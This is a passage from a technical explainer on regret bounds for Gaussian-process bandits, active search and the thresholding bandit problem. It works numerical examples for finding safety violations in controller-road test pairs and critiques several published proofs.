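The bound holds for all T at once with probability at least 1 − δ. β_T grows only logarithmically, so regret is sublinear if γ_T grows slowly enough. For continuous factors such as speed or tyre friction, Srinivas and colleagues prove a version with a larger β_t and 2 added to the bound. This version requires a fairly smooth kernel and excludes very jagged functions.

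### What a tester can conclude from it

Dividing by T gives a bound on the average regret, b = √(C₁β_Tγ_T/T). The lowest regret of any test is at most the average, so if the worst severity is greater than b, at least one test was a violation. For example, if the worst severity is 3 metres and b is 2.3 metres, some test had a severity of at least 0.7 metres. Equivalently, if none of the tested pairs was a violation, no pair has a severity above b. Noisy readings may still leave the tester unsure whether any test was a violation.

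The intervals can also certify directly that all pairs are safe, which low severity regret can't do. GP-UCB already computes the largest upper limit before every test. If that limit falls below zero, all pairs are safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The intervals hold at every time simultaneously, so the tester can check the limit after each test and stop as soon as it is below zero.

The number of tests needed for a certificate depends on the safety margin. Take nine unrelated pairs with a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.25 and δ = 0.05. If every pair has a severity of −1 and the readings average out to the true values, eight tests per pair are enough, or 72 in total. If every severity is −0.2, the tester needs 266 tests per pair, or about 2,400 in total. The number of tests rises roughly with the inverse square of the margin. If the worst pair sits exactly on the boundary,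 valid intervals will never give a certificate.

The certificate also depends on the model's accuracy. If the kernel overstates how similar the pairs are, the intervals shrink too fast and the tester may certify a system that has violations.

*Learning Performance Bounds for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) proves that a quantity computed during sampling exceeds the simple regret with high probability, and uses this to bound how badly the system can perform. Such a bound is useful even when the largest upper limit stays above zero, because it gives a maximum for how much worse the system could be than the worst case found so far.

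### The numbers for nine pairs

For nine unrelated pairs, γ_T is easy to compute, because the most informative schedule divides the tests evenly among them. With the same prior variance, noise and δ as before, C₁ is 4.97 and the theorem gives these values:

| Tests T | Half-width of intervals, β_T^(1/2), in standard deviations | γ_T | Bound on average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.5 | 17.2 | 5.04 |
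| 1,000 | 6.2 | 27.4 | 2.31 |
| 10,000 | 6.9 | 37.8 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 48.2 | 0.37 |

A tester that picked pairs at random would have an average regret of about 1.49, the expected gap between the largest of nine draws from this prior and their mean. The theorem doesn't guarantee that GP-UCB beats random choice until about 3,200 tests.

The bound is also a poor guide to how long it takes to find a violation. Suppose the worst pair has a severity of 0.8. The bound on average regret guarantees that the tester has run a violation only once it falls below 0.8, which takes about 15,500 tests. But a tester that ran each pair 13 times, for a total of 117 tests, could declare the worst pair a violation from its interval if that pair's readings averaged 0.8. Both calculations use the same intervals, so the difference comes from how the regret proof uses them.

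### Why the bound is so loose

The bound is loose partly because the intervals are wide, extending 6.2 standard deviations on each side at T = 1,000. The proof also treats each test's regret as if it equaled the interval's full width, although the true severities are rarely at opposite ends.

The last steps, the inequality with the logarithms and the Cauchy–Schwarz step, loosen the bound by roughly another factor of two. Adding up the interval widths directly, with the tests spread evenly over the nine pairs, gives an average of 1.20 at T = 1,000 instead of 2.31. An even spread makes this sum as large as possible, so 1.20 is also a valid bound.

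Using γ_T also assumes that the tester gathers as much information as possible. A tester that always ran the most uncertain pair would come close to that, but GP-UCB doesn't. Iwazaki (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, points out that a learner gains very little information when it keeps returning to the maximum. In the braking example, 1,000 tests of one pair yield an information gain of only 4.1, compared with a γ_T of 27.4. Replacing γ_T with 4.1 would reduce the bound from 2.31 to 0.90. In Iwazaki's one-dimensional experiment with 200 tests, GP-UCB's choices clustered around the maximum, and after about 30 tests its information gain grew about as slowly as if it had been testing a single point.

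Once the campaign is over, the tester knows the σ of every test it ran, so it can replace γ_T with the information it actually gathered or add up the widths. The resulting bound is often much tighter than the one available beforehand. Unfortunately, it is tightest when most of the tests repeated the same one.

### How smoothness changes the rate

The theorem is almost useless when there are many unrelated pairs. For 1,000 such pairs and 1,000 tests, γ_T is 805 and the bound on average regret is 13.9. A useful guarantee for a large set of pairs has to rely on similarity between them.

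The following rates are for d continuous factors and leave out constants. The last column also leaves out logarithms.

| Kernel | Growth of γ_T | Growth of the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | d ln T | d√T |
| Squared exponential | (ln T)^(d+1) | √T |
| Matérn, smoothness ν | T^(d/(2ν+d)) (ln T)^(2ν/(2ν+d)) | T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)) |

The squared exponential kernel assumes that severity is extremely smooth. The Matérn kernel has a parameter ν that sets the smoothness, with lower values for rougher functions, so it is often more realistic for tests where a small change in conditions can affect severity a lot.

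*On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* gives the Matérn rate in the table. The original bound, from Srinivas and colleagues, had d(d+1) in place of d in the exponent of γ_T. With three factors and ν = 2.5, the newer result lowers the exponent of the regret bound from 0.85 to 0.69. A tester then needs about 9 times as many tests to halve the bound on average regret, instead of 111 times as many.

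Iwazaki improves the rate further by using the fact that tests cluster around the maximum. GP-UCB's regret then grows as √T, up to logarithms, for Matérn kernels with ν > 2 and 2ν + d ≤ ν². This condition allows only one factor when ν = 2.5, and three factors require ν of at least 3. Under the squared exponential kernel, the bound becomes √T ln T for any number of factors. *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) relaxes the condition on ν. The paper mainly studies Thompson sampling, which draws a random function from the model and tests the point where that function is highest, but its key lemma also applies to GP-UCB.

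These improvements concern only how regret grows with T. The constants in Iwazaki's bound depend on the shape of the unknown function, including how sharply the highest peak curves and how far it stands above the next one. If two pairs in different parts of the test space are almost equally severe, the better rate may appear only after many tests. Nobody can compute these constants before testing, so the bound doesn't give a tester a number to plan with.

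Many simulators are deterministic, which allows a tighter bound on regret. *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret* (2025) shows that, without noise and with a squared exponential kernel, GP-UCB's total regret stays below a constant however many tests it runs. The bound on average regret therefore falls in proportion to 1/T, so doubling the number of tests T halves it.

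### One fixed system instead of a random one

The bound derived above treats severity as a random draw from a Gaussian process. Its 95% probability is an average over the systems the prior could produce, but an engineer has only one system to test. Another theory assumes that severity is a fixed function and limits its norm, a measure of size and roughness that depends on the kernel. For unrelated pairs with unit prior variance, the norm is the square root of the sum of squared severities, so nine pairs with typical severities of 1 metre have a norm of 3.

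Srinivas and colleagues also have a theorem for this case, with β_t = 2B + 300γ_t ln³(t/δ), where B is an upper bound on the squared norm. For the nine pairs at T = 1,000, the intervals extend about 2,800 standard deviations on each side, and the bound on average regret is more than a kilometre. The theorem shows that regret is sublinear for smooth enough kernels, but these bounds are too loose to be useful for planning tests.

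Later intervals are far narrower. Nguyen, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Value-at-Risk Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, use a version from Chowdhury and Gopalan with a half-width of

B + η√(2(γ_(t−1) + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where B now limits the norm itself. With B = 3, this gives 7.0 standard deviations for the nine pairs at T = 1,000, close to the 6.2 from the random-draw theory. The price is that someone must supply B, and a value that is too low invalidates the guarantee.

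For fixed functions, the usual analysis of GP-UCB gives regret of order γ_T√T instead of √(Tγ_T). With six factors and ν = 2.5, γ_T√T grows as T^1.05, faster than the number of tests, so the bound guarantees nothing. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports that the best algorithms, which follow a design called SupKernelUCB, reach √(Tγ_T) for fixed functions. That would be T^0.77 in the same example. SupKernelUCB works with separate batches of observations, so running plain GP-UCB doesn't provide this guarantee.

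### When contexts arrive from outside

Krause and Ong extended the bound to the arriving-context protocol. The rule is to choose the controller with the largest upper limit in the context that has arrived. The proof hardly changes, because the worst controller in that context can't have a severity above that limit. Each test's regret is still at most the width of its interval, and the sum is at most √(C₁Tβ_Tγ_T), with γ_T now computed over pairs of controller and context. For three unrelated controllers, γ_T is at most three times its value for one controller across the same contexts.

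The tester can conclude much less from this bound, however, because it guarantees only that some test came within b of the worst severity available in that test's context. That context may have been a dry road where every controller is safe.

To certify the system, the tester needs upper limits below zero in all contexts, including those that haven't come up yet. After a month of dry weather, the intervals for icy roads have narrowed only to the extent that the kernel links ice to dry asphalt. If the kernel doesn't link them, the intervals are as wide as they were before testing.

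### What no tester can beat

Cai and Scarlett (2021), in *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, prove lower bounds on regret in the fixed-function setting. For Matérn kernels, any algorithm has some function of bounded norm on which its regret grows at least as fast as T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)). This matches the rate in the table up to logarithmic factors, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

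They also bound the number of tests needed to end with a simple regret of at most ε, with an error probability of at most δ. For a Matérn kernel, it is at least of order

(η²/ε²) × (B/ε)^(d/ν) × ln(1/δ).

We can read (B/ε)^(d/ν) as roughly the number of separate places where a narrow peak of height ε could be, and η²/ε² as the number of tests needed to tell such a peak from noise. With three factors (d = 3) and ν = 2.5, halving ε multiplies the required number of tests by 9.2, as it does in the upper bound.

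The proof compares two functions that require different answers but are similar except around a peak. Suppose one system has nine unrelated pairs, each with a severity of −0.4, and another is identical except that one pair has a severity of 0.4. With a noise variance of 0.25, each test of that pair supplies 0.8²/(2 × 0.25) = 1.28 units of evidence about which system it is. To be right at least 95% of the time on both systems, a tester needs an average of at least ln(1/(2.4 × 0.05)) = 2.12 units, or about 1.7 tests. The odd pair could be any of the nine, so the tester needs about 15 tests on average to conclude that the safe system is safe. For 1,000 unrelated pairs, it needs about 1,700. No choice of test order can reduce these numbers unless there is similarity between pairs.

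For the squared exponential kernel, the lower bounds given in the sources differ only in the exponent of the logarithm. Cai and Scarlett give √T (ln T)^(d/4), while *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* lists √T (ln T)^(d/2), and both credit the same 2017 paper. The smaller exponent is probably right, since Scarlett was an author of that paper.

Less is known about lower bounds when the function is a random draw. Scarlett showed that regret with a single factor must grow at least as fast as √T, and Iwazaki's later upper bound for GP-UCB nearly matches this.

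### Bounds on lenient regret

The sum of squares in the GP-UCB proof gives a sharper result for a tester that cares only whether each test finds a violation. If the worst severity u* is positive, every miss (a test that finds no violation) has a regret of at least u*, so the number of misses is at most C₁β_Tγ_T/u*². For nine unrelated pairs with u* = 3, the bound is 591 misses in 1,000 tests and 1,528 in 100,000. In the long run, nearly all of GP-UCB's tests find violations, though they may all find the same one.

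Lenient regret sums the margins r_t − u* of the tests that miss. Since r − u* is never more than r²/(4u*), lenient regret is at most C₁β_Tγ_T/(4u*). For the nine pairs at T = 1,000 and u* = 3, this bound is 444, compared with 2,307 for severity regret. It also grows more slowly under a squared exponential kernel, as a power of ln T instead of roughly as √T. But the bound is very weak when the worst violation is shallow. At u* = 0.1 it is 13,300, so the severity regret bound is the better bound on lenient regret too.

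Saday and colleagues prove a bound on lenient regret for a harder problem, in which an adversary shifts each point after the learner has chosen it. On a test track, a shift could be the difference between the speed the engineer asked for and the speed the car reached. Their algorithm AdveRS-2 looks for the point that can absorb the largest shift with all upper limits still at or above the threshold. Its lenient regret is at most

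4β_T√(Tγ_T),

where β_T multiplies σ directly and so plays the part of β_T^(1/2) above.

The theorem requires the function to have a bounded norm and the noise to have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The threshold must be no higher than the maximum. Finally, no shift may be so large that it could take even the best point below the threshold. For a tester, this means that some violation must remain a violation, or at least stay on the boundary, under every shift that might occur. A fault that appears only between 60 and 61 km/h doesn't qualify if the driver can't hold the speed that precisely.

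A companion algorithm, AdveRS-1, works without a limit on the shifts, but its bound has an extra term equal to B times the sum of the shift sizes. With B = 3 and a shift of 0.1 in every test, this term adds 0.3 per test, so the bound on average regret does not tend to zero. Saday and colleagues show that in some problems no algorithm can avoid such a term.

Without shifts, the theorem adds little to the GP-UCB bound. When the threshold is below the maximum, a test's shortfall from the threshold can't exceed its shortfall from the maximum, so any bound on severity regret also bounds lenient regret. The theorem is mainly useful for physical tests whose settings can't be reproduced exactly.

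The paper's experiments suggest that the condition on shifts matters in practice. On a synthetic function with shifts of up to 0.5, which satisfied the condition, AdveRS-2 consistently met the threshold. With shifts of up to 1.5, which violated it, every algorithm's regret grew in proportion to the number of tests. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the carbohydrate estimates were typically off by about the amount in two slices of bread, and no algorithm achieved sublinear lenient regret.

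### Two theorems that come close to the testing problem

Nguyen and colleagues study a learner that picks both a decision and an environment, as a tester with free choice picks a controller and a context. The learner seeks the decision with the best value-at-risk, the level that performance falls below with at most a chosen probability. Their algorithm, V-UCB, picks the decision whose value-at-risk has the highest upper limit. It then picks an environment where the interval for performance contains the interval for value-at-risk, because tests in such an environment eventually narrow the value-at-risk interval. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the average regret tends to zero.

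This regret depends only on the decision. For the three braking controllers in the earlier table, with the safety margin as performance, three equally likely roads and a risk level of 10%, the value-at-risk is each controller's margin on its worst road, which is −3 for A, −1 for B and 0.2 for C. C is the best controller, so every test of A has a regret of 3.2 and every test of C has zero regret, whatever the road. A learner with low regret will mostly test C, the only controller without a violation, which is nearly the opposite of searching for violations.

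*Joint Falsification and Fidelity Settings Optimization for Validation of Safety-Critical Systems* (Baheri and Kochenderfer, 2023) addresses safety testing directly and combines two searches. An inner search looks for environments in which the system breaks its specification, using a simulator that takes little compute. An outer search adjusts the simulator's settings so that its trajectories match those of a more accurate simulator that takes more compute. The paper's regret theorem states that when the outer search uses GP-UCB, the settings converge to the best ones and cumulative regret is at most of order √T.

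The regret in this theorem measures the mismatch between the simulators, so it isn't severity regret. An outer search that picked the best settings every time would have zero regret even if the inner search never found a violation.

The proof also has two serious problems. First, it defines a round's regret as the mismatch at the best settings minus the mismatch at the chosen settings. The best settings have the smallest mismatch, so this difference is never positive, and the √T bound holds trivially for any method, including random choice. Second, the outer search looks for a minimum, but its selection score is an upper limit, which suits a search for a maximum.

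Correcting the signs wouldn't complete the proof. To bound the sum of regrets, Baheri and Kochenderfer rely on two properties of the model at the best settings: its variance never rises, and its mean converges to the true value. But the sum contains the uncertainty at the settings the algorithm chooses, which neither property limits. They then assert that the sum converges to a finite value and conclude that it is of order √T, without using γ_T or any other measure of how hard the function is to learn. If the sum did converge, regret would stay below a constant and the √T would be unnecessary.

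A sound version would reverse the sign of the mismatch, assume that the mismatch is a draw from a Gaussian process or has a bounded norm, and apply the standard theorem. The bound would be the usual one in terms of γ_T, which grows faster than √T for rough functions. The paper gives no regret bound for the inner search, where any violations would be found. Its convergence argument for that search assumes that the search reaches a stationary point, which may be only a local minimum of the safety margin, with worse violations elsewhere.

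## Upper bounds on regret measured by violations found

Counting violations avoids an arbitrary severity scale, but it requires deciding whether repeats count. If a second failure of the same pair counts as much as the first, standard bandit theory gives a regret bound that grows only logarithmically with the number of tests. If each pair counts only once, a good tester behaves quite differently, and bounding its regret requires other theorems.

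### When every hit counts

Suppose outcomes vary between runs, and each run of pair i has a fixed probability pᵢ of breaking the requirement, which counts as a hit. If every hit earns a reward of 1, the all-knowing tester always runs the pair with the highest probability, p*. A test of pair i loses Δᵢ = p* − pᵢ on average compared with that tester, and regret is the sum of these losses over all tests.

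Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi analyse the UCB rule, the forerunner of GP-UCB. It treats the pairs as unrelated and picks the one with the highest upper limit,

observed hit rate + √(α ln t / (2nᵢ)),

where nᵢ is the number of tests that pair i has already had and α sets the width of the margin.

UCB can pick an inferior pair i only if a confidence limit is wrong or if pair i has had fewer than 2α ln T/Δᵢ² tests. After that many tests, the margin is at most Δᵢ/2. If the observed rate is too high by no more than the margin, the upper limit is at most pᵢ + Δᵢ = p*. The best pair's upper limit is above p* if it is correct, so UCB picks the best pair instead. For α > 2, the probabilities of wrong limits add up to a constant over the whole campaign, however long it lasts. The expected number of tests of pair i is therefore at most 2α ln T/Δᵢ² + α/(α − 2). Multiplying by Δᵢ, which is at most 1, and adding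 up the inferior pairs gives

regret ≤ Σᵢ [2α ln T/Δᵢ + α/(α − 2)].

For example, suppose A on ice fails in 50% of runs, B on ice in 30% and B on the wet road in 10%. With α = 3, the bound is 45 ln T + 6. After 1,000 tests the bound is 317, which is higher than the average regret of 200 from choosing among the three pairs at random. After 10,000 tests it is 420, while random choice has an average regret of 2,000.

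Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret must grow logarithmically for any rule that does well whatever the hit rates are. In the long run it is at least

ln T × Σᵢ Δᵢ/kl(pᵢ, p*), with kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Here kl measures how quickly runs of pair i distinguish its rate pᵢ from p*. In the example the sum is 3.5, far below 45. Most of the difference comes from the simple proof, since later analyses lower UCB's constant to about 3.75.

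A mature system fails much less often, which makes the difference between the upper and lower bounds far larger. If the worst pair fails in 1% of runs and another in 0.5%, the upper bound for the second pair is about 1,200 ln T, while the lower bound is only 3.2 ln T. A tester that ran only the second pair would lose 0.005 violations per test, and the upper bound exceeds that tester's total loss until T reaches about 3.6 million. UCB's margin is wide enough for any results between 0 and 1, which is wider than necessary for pass-or-fail results with a failure rate near zero, because they vary very little. The KL-UCB variant computes its limits from kl and comes close to the lower bound, so it is the better choice for rare failures.

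If the gaps are tiny relative to the length of the campaign, a bound of order √(KT ln T) for K pairs is more useful. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) confirms that UCB's worst-case regret is a factor of √(ln T) above the best achievable order, √(KT).

UCB achieves low regret by repeatedly testing the same pair. In the three-pair example, it tests A on ice at least 8,267 times out of 10,000 on average, and this share tends to 100% as testing continues. The share must also tend to 100% for any other tester with sublinear regret, because each test of another pair adds at least 0.2 to regret. The repeats give a precise estimate of how often A fails on ice, which may be useful in a risk assessment, but they don't reveal a new fault.

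### When each pair counts once

Suppose that each pair gives the same result every time and counts only once. The measure is then discovery regret, which compares a tester with an all-knowing one that finds min(T, V) of the V violations. The table uses 1,000 pairs with 20 violations. One tester runs the pairs in random order without repeats, and the other finds a violation on its first test and keeps repeating that test.

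| Tests | Found in random order, on average | Discovery regret, random order | Regret per test, random order | Regret per test, repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 | 19.6 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 2 | 18 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 10 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.019 |

The random tester's regret peaks after 20 tests, when the all-knowing tester has found everything, and then falls with each discovery. The random tester ignores its results, yet its regret per test drops from 0.98 to 0.02 by test 500. Because discovery regret can't exceed V, the repeating tester's regret per test also falls, to 0.019 by test 1,000, even though it never finds the other 19 violations.

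Recall at a budget, the share of all violations found after a stated number of tests, is more informative. For the random tester, it is 10% after 100 tests. Another option is to count the tests needed to find a given share. *Active Learning for Molecular Discovery* (2026) does this in a simulated search among 1,434 candidate molecules, of which 63 are positive, by counting the observations needed to find 32 positives. Random order would take about 718 on average, so a searcher that needs 200 has clearly learned something.

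The choice of share matters a great deal when the tester draws scenarios at random and can draw the same one twice. Bubeck and colleagues give the expected number of draws needed to find k of Q items among N equally likely ones:

N/Q + N/(Q − 1) + … + N/(Q − k + 1).

With 20 violations among 1,000 scenarios, finding half takes 669 draws and finding all takes 3,598. The last violation alone takes 1,000.

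Both measures require V, which is known in a benchmark but not in a real campaign. Recall also cannot reach 100% when there are more violations than tests. With 500 tests and 2,000 violations, a perfect tester finds only 25% of them.

### Forbidding repeats

*Discovering Valuable Items from Massive Data* (Vanchinathan, Marfurt and colleagues, 2015) presents GP-Select, which applies GP-UCB's rule only to untested items. The paper compares GP-Select's total gain with that of the best T distinct items. The gain can be a severity, or 1 for a violation and 0 for a safe pair.

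The GP-UCB proof needs only a small change. Before test t, the tester has run t − 1 items, so at least one of the t best items is still untested. GP-Select picks the untested item with the highest upper limit, and that limit is at least the value of the t-th best item. The chosen item therefore falls short of the t-th best by at most the width of its interval. Adding up these shortfalls gives

regret ≤ √(C₁Tβ_T C_K),

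where C_K is the information gain from testing every item in the pool once.

The theorem assumes a fixed function of bounded norm and uses the very wide intervals that Srinivas and colleagues derived for that case. If each item is worth at most 1, regret can't exceed T. But even for a pool with only 5 units of information, a noise variance of 0.25 and δ = 0.05, the bound stays above T until T reaches about 450 million. The bound also keeps rising with T, even though the true regret returns to zero once the tester has run the whole pool. Vanchinathan and colleagues describe their β as very conservative and recommend scaling it down in practice.

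In one experiment, GP-Select chose 100,000 of 4 million logged visits to a news page, looking for visits in which the user clicked on the article. It found 8,768 clicks, so it had almost no regret relative to the "hindsight-ideal" method, which found 8,836 (a caption in the paper has 8,863). But the hindsight method was only the best fixed predictor that the researchers could fit to the full log. The log contained 143,664 clicks, so a tester that knew the labels would have found 100,000, and GP-Select's discovery regret was 91,232. This regret mostly reflects how unpredictable clicks are, since GP-Select's hit rate of 8.8% was more than twice the average of 3.6%.

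GP-Select can also reward variety. Its objective becomes

(1 − λ) × total value + λ × diversity,

where λ sets the balance and each item adds less diversity if the tester has already chosen similar ones. Even with all values known, finding the best set is computationally hard. A greedy method that adds the best item at each step guarantees 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the optimum. The regret theorem for this version therefore compares GP-Select with 63% of the optimum, and a tester that always reached 63% would have zero regret.

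### Active search

In active search, the tester maximizes its expected finds under a probability model of which pairs are violations. With one test left, the best choice is the pair most likely to be a violation. With more tests left, the value of testing pair x is

P(x is a violation) + the expected finds from the remaining tests, given the result for x.

With 1,000 pairs and five tests left, calculating the second term exactly requires considering roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ cases. The one-step greedy rule leaves out this term and always picks the pair most likely to be a violation.

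*Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2017) proposes ENS, an approximation that takes less computation. ENS assumes that after the result for x, the tester will choose all its remaining tests at once. The best choice is then the pairs with the highest probabilities, and the expected number of finds is the sum of those probabilities.

Suppose there are many unrelated pairs, each a violation with probability 0.3, and ten icy-road pairs that share one possible fault, so either all ten are violations, with probability 0.1, or none is. Greedy search never tests the icy pairs and finds 3 violations in ten tests on average. ENS gives the first icy pair a score of 0.1 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 3.43, compared with 3.0 for an unrelated pair, so it tests the icy pair. With only three tests left, an icy pair scores 0.84 and an unrelated pair 0.9, so ENS tests the unrelated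 pair. How much ENS explores therefore depends on the remaining budget, with no parameter to tune.

Jiang and colleagues tested ENS by searching a citation network for papers from the NIPS conference and a database of alloys for those that form metallic glass. They also tested it on 120 drug-screening problems, and described the compounds with two alternative sets of chemical features, ECFP4 and GpiDAPH3. Each search started from one known target. The table gives the average number of targets found in 500 tests. The two-step rule looks one test further ahead than the greedy rule.

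| Collection | Share of targets | Greedy | Two-step | ENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39,788 papers | 5.5% | 141 | 155 | 189 |
| 118,678 alloys | 4% | 450 | 452 | 466 |
| Over 100,000 compounds, ECFP4 | under 1.5% | 289 | 297 | 303 |
| Over 100,000 compounds, GpiDAPH3 | under 1.5% | 255 | 261 | 276 |

ENS found 34% more papers than greedy search, but only 4 to 8% more targets in the other collections. It did worse than greedy search over the first 80 tests on the papers because it was still exploring. The network contained 2,190 NIPS papers, so an all-knowing tester would have found 500. ENS found 189, a discovery regret of 311. Random choice would have found about 28, so ENS did nearly seven times as well.

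No theorem guarantees these gains. The earlier hardness result for polynomial-time policies assumes that a policy can learn about the model only by querying the probability of one pair at a time, conditional on fewer results than the budget allows. It places no restriction on the model. If severity varies smoothly with speed and friction, an efficient policy with a guarantee may exist, and *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* lists finding suitable conditions as an open problem. The same paper warns that looking ahead might do harm if the model is wrong.

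Safety teams often run simulations in parallel, so they choose several tests before seeing any of their results. The paper proves that in some problems, the best policy choosing one test at a time finds at least on the order of b/ln T times as many targets as the best policy choosing b at a time. The loss from batching was much smaller on ten of the drug-screening problems. With batches of 100 instead of single tests, greedy search found 208 targets instead of 270, and the batch version of ENS found 264 instead of 295.

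*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) compares finding a single violation with learning to classify the pairs. Where violations are common enough, a method for learning an accurate classifier can also be used to find a violation. The converse does not hold, because in some problems finding a violation needs only one label, while learning the classifier needs a number of labels proportional to the problem's dimension.

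### Groups that run out of violations

Renders (2017), in *Active Search for High Recall*, warns that a greedy search starting from a few known violations may miss whole groups of different ones. A bandit rule that spreads tests more widely might help, but a single pair isn't useful as a bandit arm if there is no reason to test it twice. Renders therefore uses clusters of similar items as the arms. A cluster's hit rate falls as the search finds its targets, so the method gives older results less weight when estimating the current rate.

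*Autodiscover* (2026) gives a regret bound for a rule of this kind, discounted Thompson sampling, which chooses among K search methods when screening research papers. Each unit of regret is one irrelevant paper that the reader could have avoided. Ignoring logarithms, the bound is √(KT·V_T) + K, where V_T is the total change in the methods' hit rates. (This V_T is unrelated to the number of violations V.)

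The formula can't be right as printed. If the hit rates don't change, it reduces to K, but the worst-case regret of any rule is at least of order √(KT). The paper says that the bound becomes √(KT) in that case, so at least one term is missing. The comparison also needs care because a search changes the hit rates by using up targets. A method that looks exhausted might have done well if the methods had been used in a different order.

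### Good-UCB and the missing mass

Bubeck and colleagues take a different approach in the power-grid problem, where the tester chooses among K generators that draw scenarios at random. Their algorithm, Good-UCB, estimates each generator's missing mass, the probability that its next draw is a violation nobody has found yet. The estimate, which goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, is

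number of violations seen exactly once / number of draws.

The estimate works because each violation adds almost the same amount to it, on average, as to the missing mass. If the generator draws a violation with probability p, the chance that it is still unseen after n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the expected missing mass. The chance that it has appeared exactly once is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing by n gives its contribution to the expected estimate, p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. On average the estimate is too high by at most 1/n.

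Suppose a generator has drawn 200 scenarios and found 12 distinct violations: five seen once, four twice, two three times and one four times. The estimated missing mass is 5/200, or 2.5%. A second generator has drawn 50 scenarios and found three violations, each seen once, so its estimate is 3/50, or 6%.

Good-UCB adds a margin of C√(ln(4t)/n) to each estimate and draws next from the generator with the highest total. With C = 0.5, the value used in one of the paper's simulations, the totals are 0.12 and 0.25, so it chooses the second generator. The regret theorem requires C = 4.2, which gives totals of 0.80 and 1.61. The second total exceeds 1, the maximum for a probability, and the margins make up almost all of both totals.

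The margins are wide because they hold for every possible distribution. With 95% confidence, the estimate from 200 draws is within 36 percentage points of the true value. Reducing this margin to one point would take about 255,000 draws.

If no two generators can produce the same violation, the expected number of finds by Good-UCB falls short of the greedy oracle, which knows every missing mass, by at most

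17√(Kt ln t) + 20√(Kt) + K + K ln(t/K)

after t draws. For two generators this is larger than t until about 10,300 draws, so before that it guarantees nothing. It also keeps growing, while the actual shortfall eventually returns to zero, because the proof ignores the better opportunities that remain after a poor choice.

A second theorem measures time instead. Let T(λ) be the number of draws until every generator's missing mass is at most λ. Good-UCB's time is, with high probability, at most

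T* + KS ln(8T* + 16KS ln(KS)),

where T* is the time an all-knowing tester needs to reach a slightly stricter target λ′, and S is a number that the analyst chooses. A larger S brings λ′ closer to λ but adds more draws. For two generators, keeping λ′ within about 0.8 percentage points of λ adds roughly 40 million draws. This theorem too is much more useful for showing how Good-UCB behaves in the long run than for planning a campaign.

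Suppose each of K generators draws uniformly from its own N scenarios, and a share qᵢ of generator i's scenarios are violations. As N grows, Good-UCB needs about N Σ ln(qᵢ/λ) draws, where the sum covers generators with qᵢ above λ, and no tester can do better in this limit. Using all K generators equally often takes about NK ln(q₁/λ) draws, where q₁ is the largest share. Bubeck and colleagues simulated seven generators with shares from 51.2% down to 0.8%, each half the one before. For λ = 0.8%, the formulas give 14.6N draws for Good-UCB and 29.1N for equal use. In the simulations, Good-UCB clearly beat equal use even when N was only 128, though the oracle did much better. Good-UCB also beat equal use in an artificial example where the generators overlapped, which the theorems don't cover.

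A tester can use the same counts to forecast how many new violations further draws will find. The Good–Toulmin estimate for another 200 draws from the first generator is 5 − 4 + 2 − 1 = 2. Multiplying 200 by the missing mass of 2.5% gives 5, which is too high because the missing mass shrinks with every new violation found. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) notes that the forecast works well for at most as many new draws as the tester has already made and can become unstable beyond that. For 600 more draws in this example, the estimate is −48 new violations.

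The missing mass covers only what the generator can produce. *NOVA* (2026) notes that, for AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, the estimate applies only to the current generator. A generator that never produces icy roads could have a missing mass of zero while A on ice remains undiscovered.

The estimate also assumes that all draws come from one distribution, which is false if the generator learns from earlier results. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which uses the method to search for criteria behind people's preferences, therefore applies the estimate only to the generator's final round. As a check, it compares the items found with those from a second generator built to make different proposals. If the second generator mostly rediscovers known items, little is probably missing. In safety testing, if a second generator kept finding new violations,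 the first generator's low estimate would not be evidence of safety.

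## Guarantees for sorting every pair into safe and unsafe

An engineer deciding which controller may drive on which road needs a label for every controller-road pair, including the safe ones. The pure-exploration theorems for this task bound either the errors in the final labels or the number of tests needed to make those errors rare.

### Separate pairs: the thresholding bandit

Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, compare the search for the best options to a contest and the search for all options above a threshold to an exam. Their learner has a budget of T noisy tests, treats the pairs as unrelated, and labels each pair by whether its average reading reaches the threshold. Wrong labels within a distance ε of the threshold don't count, but a single wrong label elsewhere means failure. With a threshold of zero, the difficulty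 of the exam is

H = Σᵢ (|mean severity of pair i| + ε)^(−2).

With ε = 0, H is 35.7 for the nine braking pairs. The pair C on ice, which is safe by only 20 centimetres, contributes 25 of that. Setting ε to 0.3 metres lowers H to 8.9 and makes either label acceptable for C on ice.

The distances in H are squared because the tester averages noisy readings. If the noise has variance η², the average of n readings from a pair at distance Δ from the threshold falls on the wrong side with probability at most exp(−nΔ²/(2η²)). A tester that knew the distances could make this exponent the same for every pair by testing each in proportion to 1/Δ². Then nΔ² equals T/H for every pair, and each pair's error probability is at most exp(−T/(2η²H)). With η² = 0.25, such a tester needs 97 tests to keep the chance of any wrong label below 5%. It uses 65 of them on C on ice and 11 on each of the two pairs half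 a metre from the threshold. Testing all pairs equally often would take 342 tests.

A real tester doesn't know the distances, so the APT rule (Anytime Parameter-free Thresholding) estimates them as it goes. It runs each pair once and then always tests the pair with the smallest value of

√n × (|average reading| + ε).

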